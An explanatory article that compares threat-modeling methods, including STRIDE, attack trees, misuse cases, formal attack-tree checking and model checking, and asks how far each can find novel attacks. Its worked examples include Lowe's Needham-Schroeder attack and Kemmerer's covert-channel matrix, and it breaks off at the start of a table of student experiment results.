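# How far structured threat-modeling methods reach toward novel attacks

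## Attack trees, STRIDE and misuse cases, and what makes an attack novel

Threat modeling means examining a system's design to list the ways someone could attack it and what to do about them. Engineers try to do it early, because a flaw costs less to fix in a diagram than in a finished product. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods, describes the outputs as an abstraction of the system, profiles of potential attackers, and a catalogue of threats. The abstraction and its assumptions make up the system model, which analysts study in place of the real system that attackers target.

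A threat is a possible harmful action against a particular system, whether or not anyone has tried it. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) distinguishes a threat from a vulnerability, which is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and from an attack, which is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. If a program sends passwords over a network without encrypting them, the lack of encryption is the vulnerability. The threat is that an eavesdropper could log in as somebody else, and the attack is the eavesdropper doing it. Attacks that share a mechanism form an attack class. One such class is SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program passes them on to its database.

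It is hard to judge the quality of a finished threat model. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues concede in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 Microsoft article, that there is no well-established way to measure it. One test is how many of the attacks that later happen the threat model had listed. A harder test is whether the method led its users to any attack they did not already know. Both tests apply equally to alignment reviewers, people who examine an AI model, or a plan to train or deploy one, for ways the model could act against its developers' intentions.

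### STRIDE

STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg's article appeared in Microsoft's internal journal *Interface* on 1 April 1999, and the public could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. The table condenses a later version that Shostack offered to Microsoft's developers as a teaching aid in *STRIDE chart* (2007).

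| Threat | What the attacker does | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Authentication |
| Tampering | Modifies data or code | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to people with no right to it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Stops or degrades the service | Availability |
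| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers without authorization | Authorization |

Kohnfelder and Garg gave examples of attacks under each heading and named the kinds of product at risk. For spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, they listed all software, so a team learned which kinds of attack to consider but little about where to look for them.

Shevchenko and colleagues report that Microsoft adopted STRIDE in 2002 and that it became part of the company's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of procedures for products with significant security risks. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling there, writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that early sessions relied on brainstorming. This may suit experts, but even their sessions had trouble being complete and repeatable. Most of the engineers were not experts, and the advice to think like an attacker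 meant nothing to many of them. Shostack suggests that security experts who doubt this try to think like a professional chef.

The replacement was "STRIDE per element". It starts from a data flow diagram, which models the system using four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the designers' control), processes (running code), data stores and data flows. Analysts add trust boundaries, lines that separate parts of the system with different privileges. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard had reviewed past vulnerabilities in the public register of known flaws and in the files of Microsoft's response centre, and found that threats clustered by type of element. Analysts use a chart of these clusters to see which of the six STRIDE categories to check for each element.

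Suppose a clinic lets patients book appointments online. Its diagram has one external entity (the patient), two processes (bookings and reminders), and one data store (the appointment database). Six flows connect them. The patient sends a request to the booking process and gets a page back. The booking process writes to the database and reads from it. The reminder process reads from the database and sends the patient a message.

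| Element | Check for | Number in the clinic's diagram | Cells to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | S, R | 1 | 2 |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | T, I, D | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | T, I, D | 6 | 18 |
| Total | | 10 | 35 |

If the database also serves as the clinic's log, Shostack would check it for repudiation too, since an attacker may want to delete the evidence. That raises the count to 36. The clinic is a small case. Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements, and at two to six cells per element, the largest would need 300 to 900 cells.

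A cell in this chart, such as "Tampering with the patient's request", doesn't specify how an attacker would tamper. To work that out, the analyst needs either knowledge or a threat catalogue, a stored list of known threats or attack patterns to match against the system. Hernan and colleagues use such a catalogue on a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose sales staff send in their figures over the internet. They first go through the diagram flow by flow and find the expected threats. Then they turn to a set of prebuilt threat trees from a 2006 book by Howard and Steve Lipner, where the first question about tampering with a data flow is whether it has defences against replay, such as time stamps or counters. No one has mentioned any, so a salesman who wants to win a trip to Hawaii could submit the same valid sales data twice. The four authors, all security professionals, had missed this attack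 in their own analysis until they used the trees.

The chart has limits that its makers acknowledge. Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere. It covers the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and an organisation concerned with privacy, for example, might want to check external entities for information disclosure, which the chart omits. The categories also overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, an engineer's blog post, warns that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains privileges can usually go on to tamper with data. This overlap does little harm when the aim is to find threats, because finding the same threat in two cells only takes extra time. A more serious limit is that the analyst examines elements one at a time, while threats often arise when engineers join systems together, so Hernan and colleagues do not claim that a full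 chart proves a system secure. They report that in nearly every case the method revealed a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they give no figures.

STRIDE remains in use. A university course chapter, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), still teaches it.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal instead of the parts of the system. Schneier (1999) popularized the technique with *Attack Trees*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, but the idea was older. Schneier had filed for a patent on it in December 1996, and *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Associates) points to a 1994 textbook by Ed Amoroso. *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) goes back further, to the "threat logic trees" of a researcher named Weiss, who had adapted them from fault trees,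 the diagrams safety engineers use to trace the possible causes of a failure.

The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the root of the tree and the ways to reach it below, then breaks each of these down in turn. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node but all of those under an AND node. Once the tree is complete, the analyst gives each leaf a value, such as the step's cost to the attacker, and carries the values upwards. An OR node takes the value of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's values.

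Here is a small tree for the clinic, with invented costs.

- Read a named patient's appointments (OR): $300
  - Log in as the patient (OR): $300
    - Guess the password by automated trial: $800
    - Phish for the password (AND): $300
      - Build a copy of the login page: $200
      - Lure the patient to it: $100
  - Take the data from the database (OR): $1,000
    - Bribe a clerk: $5,000
    - Use SQL injection on the booking form: $1,000
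  - Intercept a reminder (AND): $1,900
    - Break into the network that carries it: $1,500
    - Pick out the patient's messages: $400

The cost at the root is min(min(800, 200 + 100), min(5,000, 1,000), 1,500 + 400) = min(300, 1,000, 1,900) = 300, so phishing is the cheapest attack.

Suppose the clinic sends a one-time code to the patient's phone at each login, and getting round the code adds $2,000 to both ways of logging in. Guessing then costs $2,800 and phishing $2,300. The cost at the root rises only to $1,000, because the attacker can use the booking form instead. Schneier recommends "what if" calculations like this, and his longest example, a tree for reading mail encrypted with the program PGP, shows why. Breaking the encryption is poor value for an attacker compared with using a keyboard sniffer or a hidden camera, but PGP users argued mostly about key length.

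Adding an attack that the analysts forgot would put another branch under some OR node, which could lower the minimum cost but never raise it. So if the estimates on the leaves are right, the clinic knows that the cheapest attack costs at most $1,000. The clinic would much rather know that it costs at least $1,000, but that follows only if the tree is also complete.

Schneier's instructions for completing an attack tree are to think of all the attacks against each goal, then give the tree to someone else who adds more, and to repeat this over months if necessary. He grants that analysts may still forget an attack, but says they will improve with practice. Shevchenko and colleagues write that the method assumes analysts with high expertise and gives no guidelines for finding sub-goals or attacks. Shostack (2014) tries to supply some in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his book *Threat Modeling*.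 An analyst who is stuck can split the first level into physical access, subverting software and subverting a person, or go through the product's life from design to disposal. The analyst can then check the tree for gaps against an existing catalogue, such as STRIDE or a library of attacks.

### Misuse cases

Misuse cases grew out of use cases, which describe step by step how somebody gets something useful done with a system, such as booking an appointment. In *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl (2000) used this format to describe what should not happen. Røstad recounts in *An extended misuse case notation* that John McDermott and Chris Fox had earlier written similar "abuse cases" but kept them in separate diagrams. Sindre and Opdahl put use and misuse cases in one diagram, with the misuse cases in inverted colours, so that a reader can see which ordinary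 function an attacker would exploit.

Sindre and Opdahl's follow-up paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, defines a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. Whoever starts it is called a mis-actor, or misuser. The team first writes the ordinary use cases, because a system with no use has no misuse either. It then adds the likely misusers and what they would do. Then it looks for use cases that a misuse case would include, because an attacker can often carry out much of an attack using the system's normal functions. The designers decide later how to stop the misuse. The written description follows a template, and a shortened one for the clinic might read as follows.

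| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Read another patient's appointments |
| Misuser profile | Someone who knows the patient, such as a relative or an employer; modest technical skill |
| Precondition | The clinic accepts a password alone at login |
| Assumption | The patient cannot tell a copied login page from the real one |
| Basic path | The misuser copies the login page and sends the patient a link to the copy. The patient types in the password. The misuser logs in to the real site and opens the list of appointments. |
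| Alternate path | The misuser guesses the password |
| Capture points | The site asks for a code from the patient's phone, or warns the patient of a login from a new device |
| Worst case threat | The misuser reads every appointment until the password changes, and nobody notices |

This is the phishing branch of the attack tree told as a story. It leaves out the costs and most of the alternatives, but adds a person with a motive and a set of conditions the misuse depends on. The clinic could stop the misuse by breaking any one of these conditions. A manager who would not read a tree can follow the story. Røstad uses the notation to show insiders, who are misusers with legitimate access. Her example is the emergency override in hospital record systems. It must always work, so staff can use it to snoop.

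### Where the entries come from

All three methods produce a list, but they fill it differently. In STRIDE the diagram and the chart fix the cells in advance, so two teams with the same diagram will at least look in the same places, and the catalogue suggests what to look for there. Both the chart and the catalogue record experience, since the chart summarises past vulnerabilities and Microsoft's threat trees grew as people discovered new attacks. An engineer can learn of an unfamiliar attack from such a catalogue, as the replay question shows, but only if someone already knew of the attack when the catalogue was last revised.

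Analysts think up most of the entries in an attack tree or a misuse case themselves. Sonderen observes that building a tree relies heavily on personal experience and that trees vary a good deal as a result. Sindre and Opdahl argue that computer criminals are creative, that analysts have to be equally creative, and that writing out misuse cases may give them new ideas. Misuse cases could then lead analysts to attacks outside any catalogue, but Sindre and Opdahl offer this as a hope. They had tried the approach on several small examples and called for an evaluation in industry. Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, goes a little further and treats the process as a game. Analysts write use and misuse cases in response to each other, and each round brings out more detailed threats, though the analysts still have to think of those threats themselves.

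The contrast is only partial, because STRIDE's users also brainstorm within the cells, and a clinic could use a ready-made attack tree as its catalogue. The important question for each listed threat is whether the analysts already knew it, read it in a catalogue, or worked it out.

### Grades of novelty

People who say a method finds "new" attacks may mean several things. The weakest is a new instance, which is a known attack class at a new place in a system, such as the double submission at Fabrikam. Hernan and colleagues say that attack is not novel, and Kohnfelder and Garg included replay among their examples of spoofing in 1999, with a bank debit instead of the sales figures. An engineer who wants to ship a safe product may ask for nothing more, since a known attack in an unexamined place can do as much damage as an original one.

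A transferred class is an attack class that someone has described elsewhere but that is missing from the lists used for this kind of system. Suppose a team building a database application in 2006 still worked only from Kohnfelder and Garg's examples, which don't include SQL injection. The attack was publicly known by then, and Hernan and colleagues mention it in passing as something any such application must withstand. To find it, the team would have had to transfer the class from a source outside its list.

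The strongest grade of novelty is a new class, an attack whose mechanism nobody had publicly described before. A standard example is the timing attack that the cryptographer Paul Kocher published in 1996, in which an attacker works out a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to do its calculations.

These grades depend on the date and on how the mechanism is defined. Timing attacks were a new class in 1996, but a team that finds one in a new product today has found a new instance of a known class. How broadly the mechanism is described matters even more. If "information disclosure" counted as a mechanism, Kocher's attack would not have been new when he published it, and neither would any future leak. STRIDE's six categories are so broad that nearly any attack fits one of them. A method should get no credit for an attack just because the attack fits one of its categories.

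Whether an attack is out-of-model is separate from whether it is novel. An out-of-model attack uses behaviour that the system model leaves out. For example, a hidden camera could film a patient's screen, but the clinic's diagram shows a page going to the patient without showing the screen, the light or the room. This attack is hardly novel, since Schneier's PGP attack tree includes a secret camera, as well as equipment that picks up a monitor's radio emissions. He could include them because a tree that starts from a goal does not confine the analyst to the elements of a diagram.

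An attack's class can be known or new, and either kind can fall inside or outside the model. Replay at Fabrikam and the camera are both known classes, but only replay is in the model. Kocher's attack was a new class and lay outside any model that omits how long a process takes. SQL injection was also a new class when somebody first thought of it, but it travelled along an ordinary flow from a form to a database, which a data flow diagram of the website would have shown. STRIDE provides a cell for an in-model attack, and a sufficiently clever analyst might fill it. An out-of-model attack may have no cell, and a formal guarantee about the model would not cover it either.

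### Recall and precision

Researchers who compare methods usually draw up a reference list of the threats to a test system, then score the analysts' lists with two fractions. Recall is the share of threats on the reference list that the analysts found. Precision is the share of the analysts' reported threats that were correct. If experts agree on 20 threats to the clinic, and a team reports 15, of which 12 are correct and on the experts' list, then recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/15, or 80%.

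Shevchenko and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's STRIDE method in which analysts reported few false threats but missed quite a lot of real ones. They describe the opposite pattern for Security Cards, a deck of 42 prompts for brainstorming about unusual attacks. Its users identify almost all types of threat but also report many false ones.

Neither recall nor precision measures novelty. The experts who write the reference list can include only threats they know, so a team loses no recall by missing a new class of attack. If the team finds one and the examiners accept only listed threats, the discovery counts as an error and lowers the team's precision. To avoid this, the examiners have to judge each unlisted threat on its merits, which takes more work and requires them to recognise an attack they did not think of.

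## Theory: what a systematic list can guarantee

Nobody can prove that a threat list contains every attack on a real system, because nobody has a complete description of a real system. A weaker guarantee is possible for a system model with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, because an analyst or a computer can go through everything the model allows. A list is complete relative to a model M and a security property P, such as "nobody outside the clinic reads another person's appointments", if every behaviour of M that breaks P matches an entry on the list.

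The clinic needs a guarantee of this kind before it can treat the $1,000 at the root of its attack tree as the least an attacker must spend. Even then, the figure covers only attacks that can be represented in the model, which excludes the camera pointed at a patient's screen.

### From a tree to a set of attacks

Schneier explained attack trees by example and, as Mantel and Probst (2019) point out, gave no formal semantics, meaning an exact rule for which attacks a tree stands for. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), supplied one. They treat an attack as a collection of leaves that the attacker carries out together, and a tree as a set of such attacks, which they call an attack suite. Three rules produce the suite:

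- A leaf stands for a single attack with a single step.
- An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its children.
- For an AND node, take one attack from each child and merge them, in every possible combination.

The clinic's tree reduces to five attacks: {guess the password}, {copy the login page, lure the patient}, {bribe a clerk}, {use SQL injection} and {break into the network, pick out the messages}. This list leaves out the intermediate nodes, so two analysts who group the same attacks under different headings have drawn equivalent trees. Mauw and Oostdijk give rewriting rules that turn one into the other.

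The semantics also shows which calculations an analyst can safely carry up a tree. The cost of the cheapest attack is the same whether the analyst works on the tree or on the suite, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). The cost of defending against every attack can differ between the two. Suppose an attacker has to copy the login page and then lure the patient by email or by text message. Stopping the copy would cost the clinic $3,000, and stopping each kind of message would cost $5,000. Working up the tree gives a cheapest defence of min(3,000, 5,000 + 5,000) = $3,000. Working from the suite, which holds one attack by email and one by text, gives min(3,000, 5,000) + min(3,000, 5,000) = $6,000, because this calculation counts the cost of stopping the copy twice.

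None of this helps show that a tree is complete. Mauw and Oostdijk take the tree's leaves as the set of possible steps, so a tree that omits an attack still has an exact meaning, but its attack suite is smaller. Identifying a missing attack requires a description of the system that does not come from the tree.

### Checking a tree against a system

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) adds that description. It models the system as a set of states and the permitted moves between them, so a behaviour is a path through the states. Each node of the tree has a start condition and an end condition instead of a short name, and represents the set G of all paths from one to the other. The paper compares G with R, the set of paths produced by combining the node's children by OR, by AND or in sequence.

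| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | R and G overlap | At least one listed way reaches the goal |
| Under-Match | R lies within G | Every listed way reaches the goal |
| Over-Match | G lies within R | No way of reaching the goal is missing |
| Match | R = G | Nothing is missing and nothing is superfluous |

A tree with Over-Match at every node is complete relative to its model. Audinot and colleagues recommend this property for defenders choosing countermeasures. Under-Match is enough for someone who only wants to find a vulnerability.

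Their example is a burglar who wants to reach a safe in the back room of a two-room building without appearing on camera. He can climb through the back room's window if it is open. If it is shut, he has to collect two keys, unlock two doors and switch off the camera. A tree that splits the goal into "window open" and "window shut" passes the Match test at its root. They then add a roof window to the model and specify in both branches that it is shut. The tree now fails Over-Match, because a burglar can reach the safe through an open roof window, a path that belongs to neither branch. A program could report this path to an analyst who may never have thought of it, but only because somebody put the roof window in the model.

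Audinot and colleagues expect that a tree drawn by a person will rarely have full Match. Experts start from a few example scenarios, which ensures little more than Meet, and trees borrowed from a similar system may not fit the new one. Checking OR nodes and sequences takes polynomial time, but some checks on AND nodes are NP-complete or co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The group was building a tool to generate trees from system models and found that people still had to break some of the goals into subgoals.

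Another approach uses a computer to list the attack paths instead of drawing a tree. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths that end with the intruder's success. Red teams, who attack a system to test it, used to draw these graphs by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) judged this impractical beyond a hundred nodes and used a model checker instead. A model checker is a program that explores the states of a model and, if a property fails, returns a path to the failure, called a counterexample. If the property is "the intruder never controls the database", each counterexample is an attack. According to the book *Information Assurance*, generating all the counterexamples was a new use of model checking. Because the graph is built from all of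 them, it is complete relative to the model.

Sheyner and colleagues tried their tool on a small network, but *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) warns that attack graphs for larger networks can easily become far too big. In that paper's model, each step is an exploit, listed with the conditions the attacker needs and the change the exploit brings about. A search can reveal a chain of exploits that no one had put together, but a person has to enter each exploit first.

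### A search that found an unknown attack

The steps of a model can be ordinary abilities, such as reading or sending a message, and don't have to be known exploits. Gavin Lowe's work on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol is the best evidence that a search over such abilities can find an attack that experts have missed.

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978 to let two parties on a network verify each other's identity. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a secret key, which only they can use to decrypt it. Each also generates a nonce, a random number used for one run of the protocol. Apart from the steps that fetch the public keys, a run between Alice and her bank has three messages.

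| Message | From and to | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to the bank | Alice's nonce, Alice's name | The bank |
| 2 | The bank to Alice | Alice's nonce, the bank's nonce | Alice |
| 3 | Alice to the bank | The bank's nonce | The bank |

When message 2 returns Alice's nonce, she concludes that she has reached the bank, since only the bank could have decrypted message 1. The bank likewise concludes that it has reached Alice when message 3 returns the bank's nonce. People accepted this reasoning for 17 years, and a 1989 paper on a logic of authentication contained a proof that the protocol was correct.

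Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that the bank's conclusion does not follow. His intruder, here called Ivan, is a legitimate user of the network who can also intercept messages. The attack begins when Alice opens an honest session with Ivan.

| Step | From and to | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Ivan | Alice's nonce, Alice's name | Ivan |
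| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to the bank | Alice's nonce, Alice's name | The bank |
| 3 | The bank to Alice, but Ivan intercepts it | Alice's nonce, the bank's nonce | Alice |
| 4 | Ivan to Alice | The message from step 3, unchanged | Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Ivan | The bank's nonce | Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to the bank | The bank's nonce | The bank |

Ivan cannot decrypt the message he intercepts in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice, who can. She expects a reply from Ivan containing her nonce and a new one, and the forwarded message has this form. She decrypts it, mistakes the bank's nonce for Ivan's, and sends that nonce to him in step 5. After step 6 the bank believes it is talking to Alice. Ivan now knows both nonces, and if the bank accepts them as proof of identity, he can ask it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his.

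In a longer paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe used a model checker called FDR to produce the attack. He modeled Alice, the bank and the intruder as processes. The intruder could overhear or intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted for him, make up new messages from nonces he knew, and replay messages he could not read. The protocol had to ensure that the bank completed a session with Alice only if she had started one with the bank. FDR searched for a sequence of events that violated this requirement and found the attack above. Such checks typically took less than two minutes.

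It isn't clear from the two papers whether Lowe or the program found the attack first. The 1995 paper does not mention FDR, and the later one says he had already reported the attack. But the model contained only the rules of the protocol and the intruder's abilities, and the program derived the attack from them. No threat catalogue could have supplied this attack, since nobody had published it. Still, it was less novel than the story suggests. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, classes it as a man-in-the-middle attack, which makes it a new instance of a broad class, in a protocol that specialists had studied for years.

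The repair puts the sender's name inside message 2. Alice would then find the bank's name in step 4, where she expects Ivan's, and stop. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol when Alice and the bank could each take part in one run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a system with more users and more runs would imply an attack on this small one. His result is therefore complete relative to the model for networks of every size. It doesn't give a procedure for all protocols. As the tutorial explains, the problem is undecidable when the number of runs has no limit, so a tool for the general case may never finish.

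### The shared resource matrix

Lowe's search ran on a computer, but a person can also work through a model by hand. Richard Kemmerer devised a way to do this for covert channels, which let two programs communicate through something not intended for communication. Such channels matter in systems that keep secrets from some of their own programs. In 1983 people mostly looked for them ad hoc. Kemmerer instead proposed a table in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation modifies it.

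A simplified version of his example uses three attributes of a shared file. Before reading the file, a program has to open it, which adds the program to the list of readers. Before writing to the file, a program has to lock it, which is possible only while the list of readers is empty.

| | Write | Read | Open | Close | Lock | Unlock | Ask whether locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | M | R | | | | | |
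| Lock | R | | R | | R, M | R, M | R |
| List of readers | | R | R, M | R, M | R | | |

The analyst next fills in indirect references. "Lock" checks the list of readers before setting the lock, and "Ask whether locked" refers to the lock. A program that asks whether the file is locked can therefore learn something about the readers, so the analyst puts an R in the bottom right cell.

Suppose that a trusted program holds a secret and has permission to read this file but not to write to it, while an untrusted program may write to the file but not read it. The trusted program cannot pass the secret on through the contents or the lock, because changing either requires write access. But it can change the list of readers, by opening the file to signal a 1 or leaving it closed to signal a 0. The untrusted program tries to lock the file and then checks whether it is locked. If it isn't, the attempt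 failed because a program is reading the file, so the bit is 1. With many files, the two programs can transmit a great deal. Kemmerer also found a channel through the lock itself, which two programs can use if both have write access.

A storage channel works by altering a stored value, so it needs an attribute that one program can change and another can detect. The matrix cuts down the work because the analyst can discard any row not marked as both changeable and detectable. For each remaining row, someone has to think of a scenario in which the two programs coordinate their signals, and Kemmerer writes that this step takes imagination and insight. He claims that the method raises confidence that the analyst has found all the channels, but doesn't guarantee it.

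Timing channels need a clock, which the table above lacks. Kemmerer adds one to his own table, along with an operation that lets a program give up the processor before its turn ends. One program can then signal by how long it keeps the processor, while the other measures the wait. He calculates a top rate of 6,369 bits per second, assuming no noise and nothing else running on the machine. According to the lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels*, the method works only for storage channels. Kemmerer's example suggests a milder criticism, since the matrix shows that programs share the processor but the analyst has to work out how they could use it to signal.

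On Multicians, a site about the operating system Multics, an engineer recalls concluding that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, which is the general idea behind the matrix. A colleague had shown that one program could send text to another by causing page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory. An analyst who applies this rule can ask of every resource, even one that seems harmless, who shares it and what they can notice. Decades later, the rule also applies to processor side channels, but only if the analyst knows which parts of the chip are shared between programs.

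### Where the guarantee ends

An analysis can miss a channel if the model it uses leaves something out. In Kemmerer's plain-English description, the list of readers has no maximum length. In a working program the list would have a limit, so one program could fill it and cause another to get an error, which creates another channel. He therefore recommends repeating the analysis on the formal specification and then on the code. Doing this revealed an attribute missing from the first table, the result that an operation returns.

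A model can also include the right element but describe it too coarsely. Lowe's proof assumes that an intruder can replay an encrypted message only as a whole. Some systems encrypt with cipher block chaining, which under certain conditions lets an intruder cut a message into pieces that are still validly encrypted. Lowe says his proof does not hold for such systems. The repaired protocol has the same messages whether or not they can be cut this way, so a diagram of who sends what to whom would not show the difference.

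The model of the attacker matters just as much. Lowe's attack starts when Alice chooses to contact Ivan, which she can do because he is a user of the network. If the model had made the intruder a complete outsider, step 1 could not have occurred, and the same search on the same protocol would have missed the attack. Analysts can always enlarge a model, as the safety method STPA does by including operators and managers, but they have to decide what to add because they can't find it by searching the old model.

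### The argument that STRIDE covers every attack

STRIDE's creators do not claim that it is complete, but its table of six threats and six properties makes it tempting to infer that STRIDE offers completeness without a formal model or a search. This inference has four premises and two conclusions.

1. Every attack breaks some security property.
2. Authentication, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorization are all the security properties there are.
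3. Each STRIDE category covers the attacks that break one of them.
4. So every attack falls under at least one category.
5. Analysts who use STRIDE consider the categories at every element of the system.
6. So analysts who finish the chart will have listed every attack.

Premise 1 is true more or less by definition. Whether premise 2 is true depends on how broadly one defines the six properties. Suppose an employer notices that an employee visits the clinic's website every Monday and guesses at an illness without breaking into any records. If confidentiality covers only the records, this attack violates none of the six properties. The attack does fit if confidentiality covers anything someone would rather keep private, but that makes the category very wide. Premise 5 is false as stated because the STRIDE chart omits some combinations, such as information disclosure at external entities, and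 the diagram omits parts of the system.

Even if all the premises hold, step 6 does not follow. Step 4 is about classifying an attack that someone has already identified, whereas an analyst looking at an empty cell has to start from the category and come up with the attacks. An analyst could classify every attack correctly and still be unable to find any. For example, "attacks by day" and "attacks by night" together cover every attack, but no one would expect these categories to help an analyst find one.

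This sort of coverage is easy to achieve, as the semantics of Audinot and colleagues shows. A leaf in their trees stands for every path from its starting condition to its end condition. A tree with the single leaf "reach the safe unseen" therefore misses no path, including the one through the roof, but a guard could do nothing with it. A complete list is useful only if its entries are specific enough to act on. Lowe's search produced such an entry, a sequence of six messages, because FDR had rules for constructing it. The entry "information disclosure at the booking process" comes with no rules for constructing the specific attacks it covers.

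A defender of STRIDE can reply that a category still directs attention to a place. Someone who has to fill in "information disclosure" for the booking process will ask what an outsider could learn from it, and may think of error messages or even its response time. Without the chart, the analyst might never have considered that process. This is a good reply, and Kemmerer's matrix supports it, since his analysts also have to imagine the last step themselves and use the table to see where to look.

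Analysts learn more than that from the matrix, however. An R and an M in the same row identify the attribute that would carry the signal, the operations that change it and the operations that detect the change. A STRIDE cell identifies only an element and a kind of harm, not the mechanism. Before Kocher published the timing attack in 1996, an analyst could have considered information disclosure at a process that decrypts messages, written down "reads the key from memory" and moved on, thinking the cell was complete. The reply therefore supports only the claim that the chart makes analysts look in places they would otherwise skip. Experiments are needed to show whether they then find more.

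### What observation can settle

If theory can't show that a list is complete for the real system, experience may not be able to either. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that calling a system secure predicts that certain bad things will never happen. A breach refutes that prediction, but no period without a breach can confirm it, however long. This means that experience can confirm the claim that a system is insecure but can't refute it.

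| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This system is secure | Nothing | A breach |
| This system is insecure | A breach | Nothing |
| These defences are sufficient | Nothing | A breach despite the defences |
| This defence is necessary | Nothing | Nothing |

Herley cares most about the last row. Refuting the claim that a defence is necessary would require a secure system without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley has used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. New attacks can therefore add defences to the list, but no observation can remove one. The results can be absurd. A user with 100 accounts who follows the advice to have a different strong password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits,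 which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

The argument also applies to formal proofs, because they rest on assumptions about the attacker. If an analyst wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will reveal the error. Lowe's assumption about splitting messages is of this sort. Wrongly assuming that attackers can do something only leads to an unnecessary defence, and nobody will ever notice the error.

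The claim that a threat list is complete is useful because it can be refuted. It implies that defences against everything on the list are sufficient, so a single unlisted attack disproves it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of such refutations. Drawing on Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, it proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples. The Needham-Schroeder protocol fits this proposal well. Its designers made a claim, others published a proof, Lowe found a counterexample, and the repaired protocol came with a better proof and a list of the assumptions under which it holds.

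Herley could accept all of this, since he agrees that claims of sufficiency are open to correction. His complaint is that lists only grow, and counterexamples make them grow faster. But within a model, one can also test whether a precaution is necessary. Removing the name from Lowe's repaired message and running FDR again brings the attack back. If another precaution is removed and a complete search finds no attack, that precaution was unnecessary relative to that model. Herley would answer, correctly, that this result holds for the model and establishes nothing about what will happen to real users. It still gives a designer a reason to drop a measure, and anyone who disagrees can challenge that reason by naming the behaviour that the model lacks.

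Herley also suggests a remedy, which is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. No evidence can refute the claim that checking for replay improves security, so an analyst could instead claim that among sales systems that attackers target with replayed orders, those that check for replay will lose less money, which could turn out to be false. An analyst can make a threat list testable in the same way, by predicting that every successful attack on the clinic in the next two years will match an entry.

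## Experiments: how many threats analysts find

The STRIDE chart can direct an analyst to a part of the system, but it takes an experiment to show whether the analyst finds threats there. In most such experiments, researchers teach people a method, give them a description of a system, and mark the threats they write down, usually against a reference list. The marking scheme matters as much as the scores because it determines whether analysts get credit for a valid threat that isn't on the list.

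### Students with the catalogue in front of them

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013) published what they describe as the first measurement of STRIDE's effectiveness and the effort it requires. Microsoft had by then used STRIDE for more than a decade. The main results come from 41 students in the last year of a master's in computer science, who worked in ten teams of three to five. They attended three lectures of two and a half hours and a four-hour lab session, then had about ten days to finish the work at home. The students received more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most.

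The system was a platform on which a newspaper produces digital editions, sells advertising and serves its subscribers. It had about 50 pages of documentation. Each team drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the platform and looked up which STRIDE categories to check for each element. To identify threats, the teams used the threat trees in Howard and Lipner's 2006 book, the same catalogue that revealed the replay attack at Fabrikam. They had to assume that the platform had no authentication, logging or encryption.

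Two authors marked the reports. They first decided which leaves of the threat trees applied to the platform, which came to about 60. They counted a reported threat as correct if it clearly matched a leaf, applied under the assumptions and was realistic. If a leaf applied and the team gave no example of it, they counted a missed threat. The table gives their counts, with precision and recall for each team.

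| Team | Correct | Missed | Incorrect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
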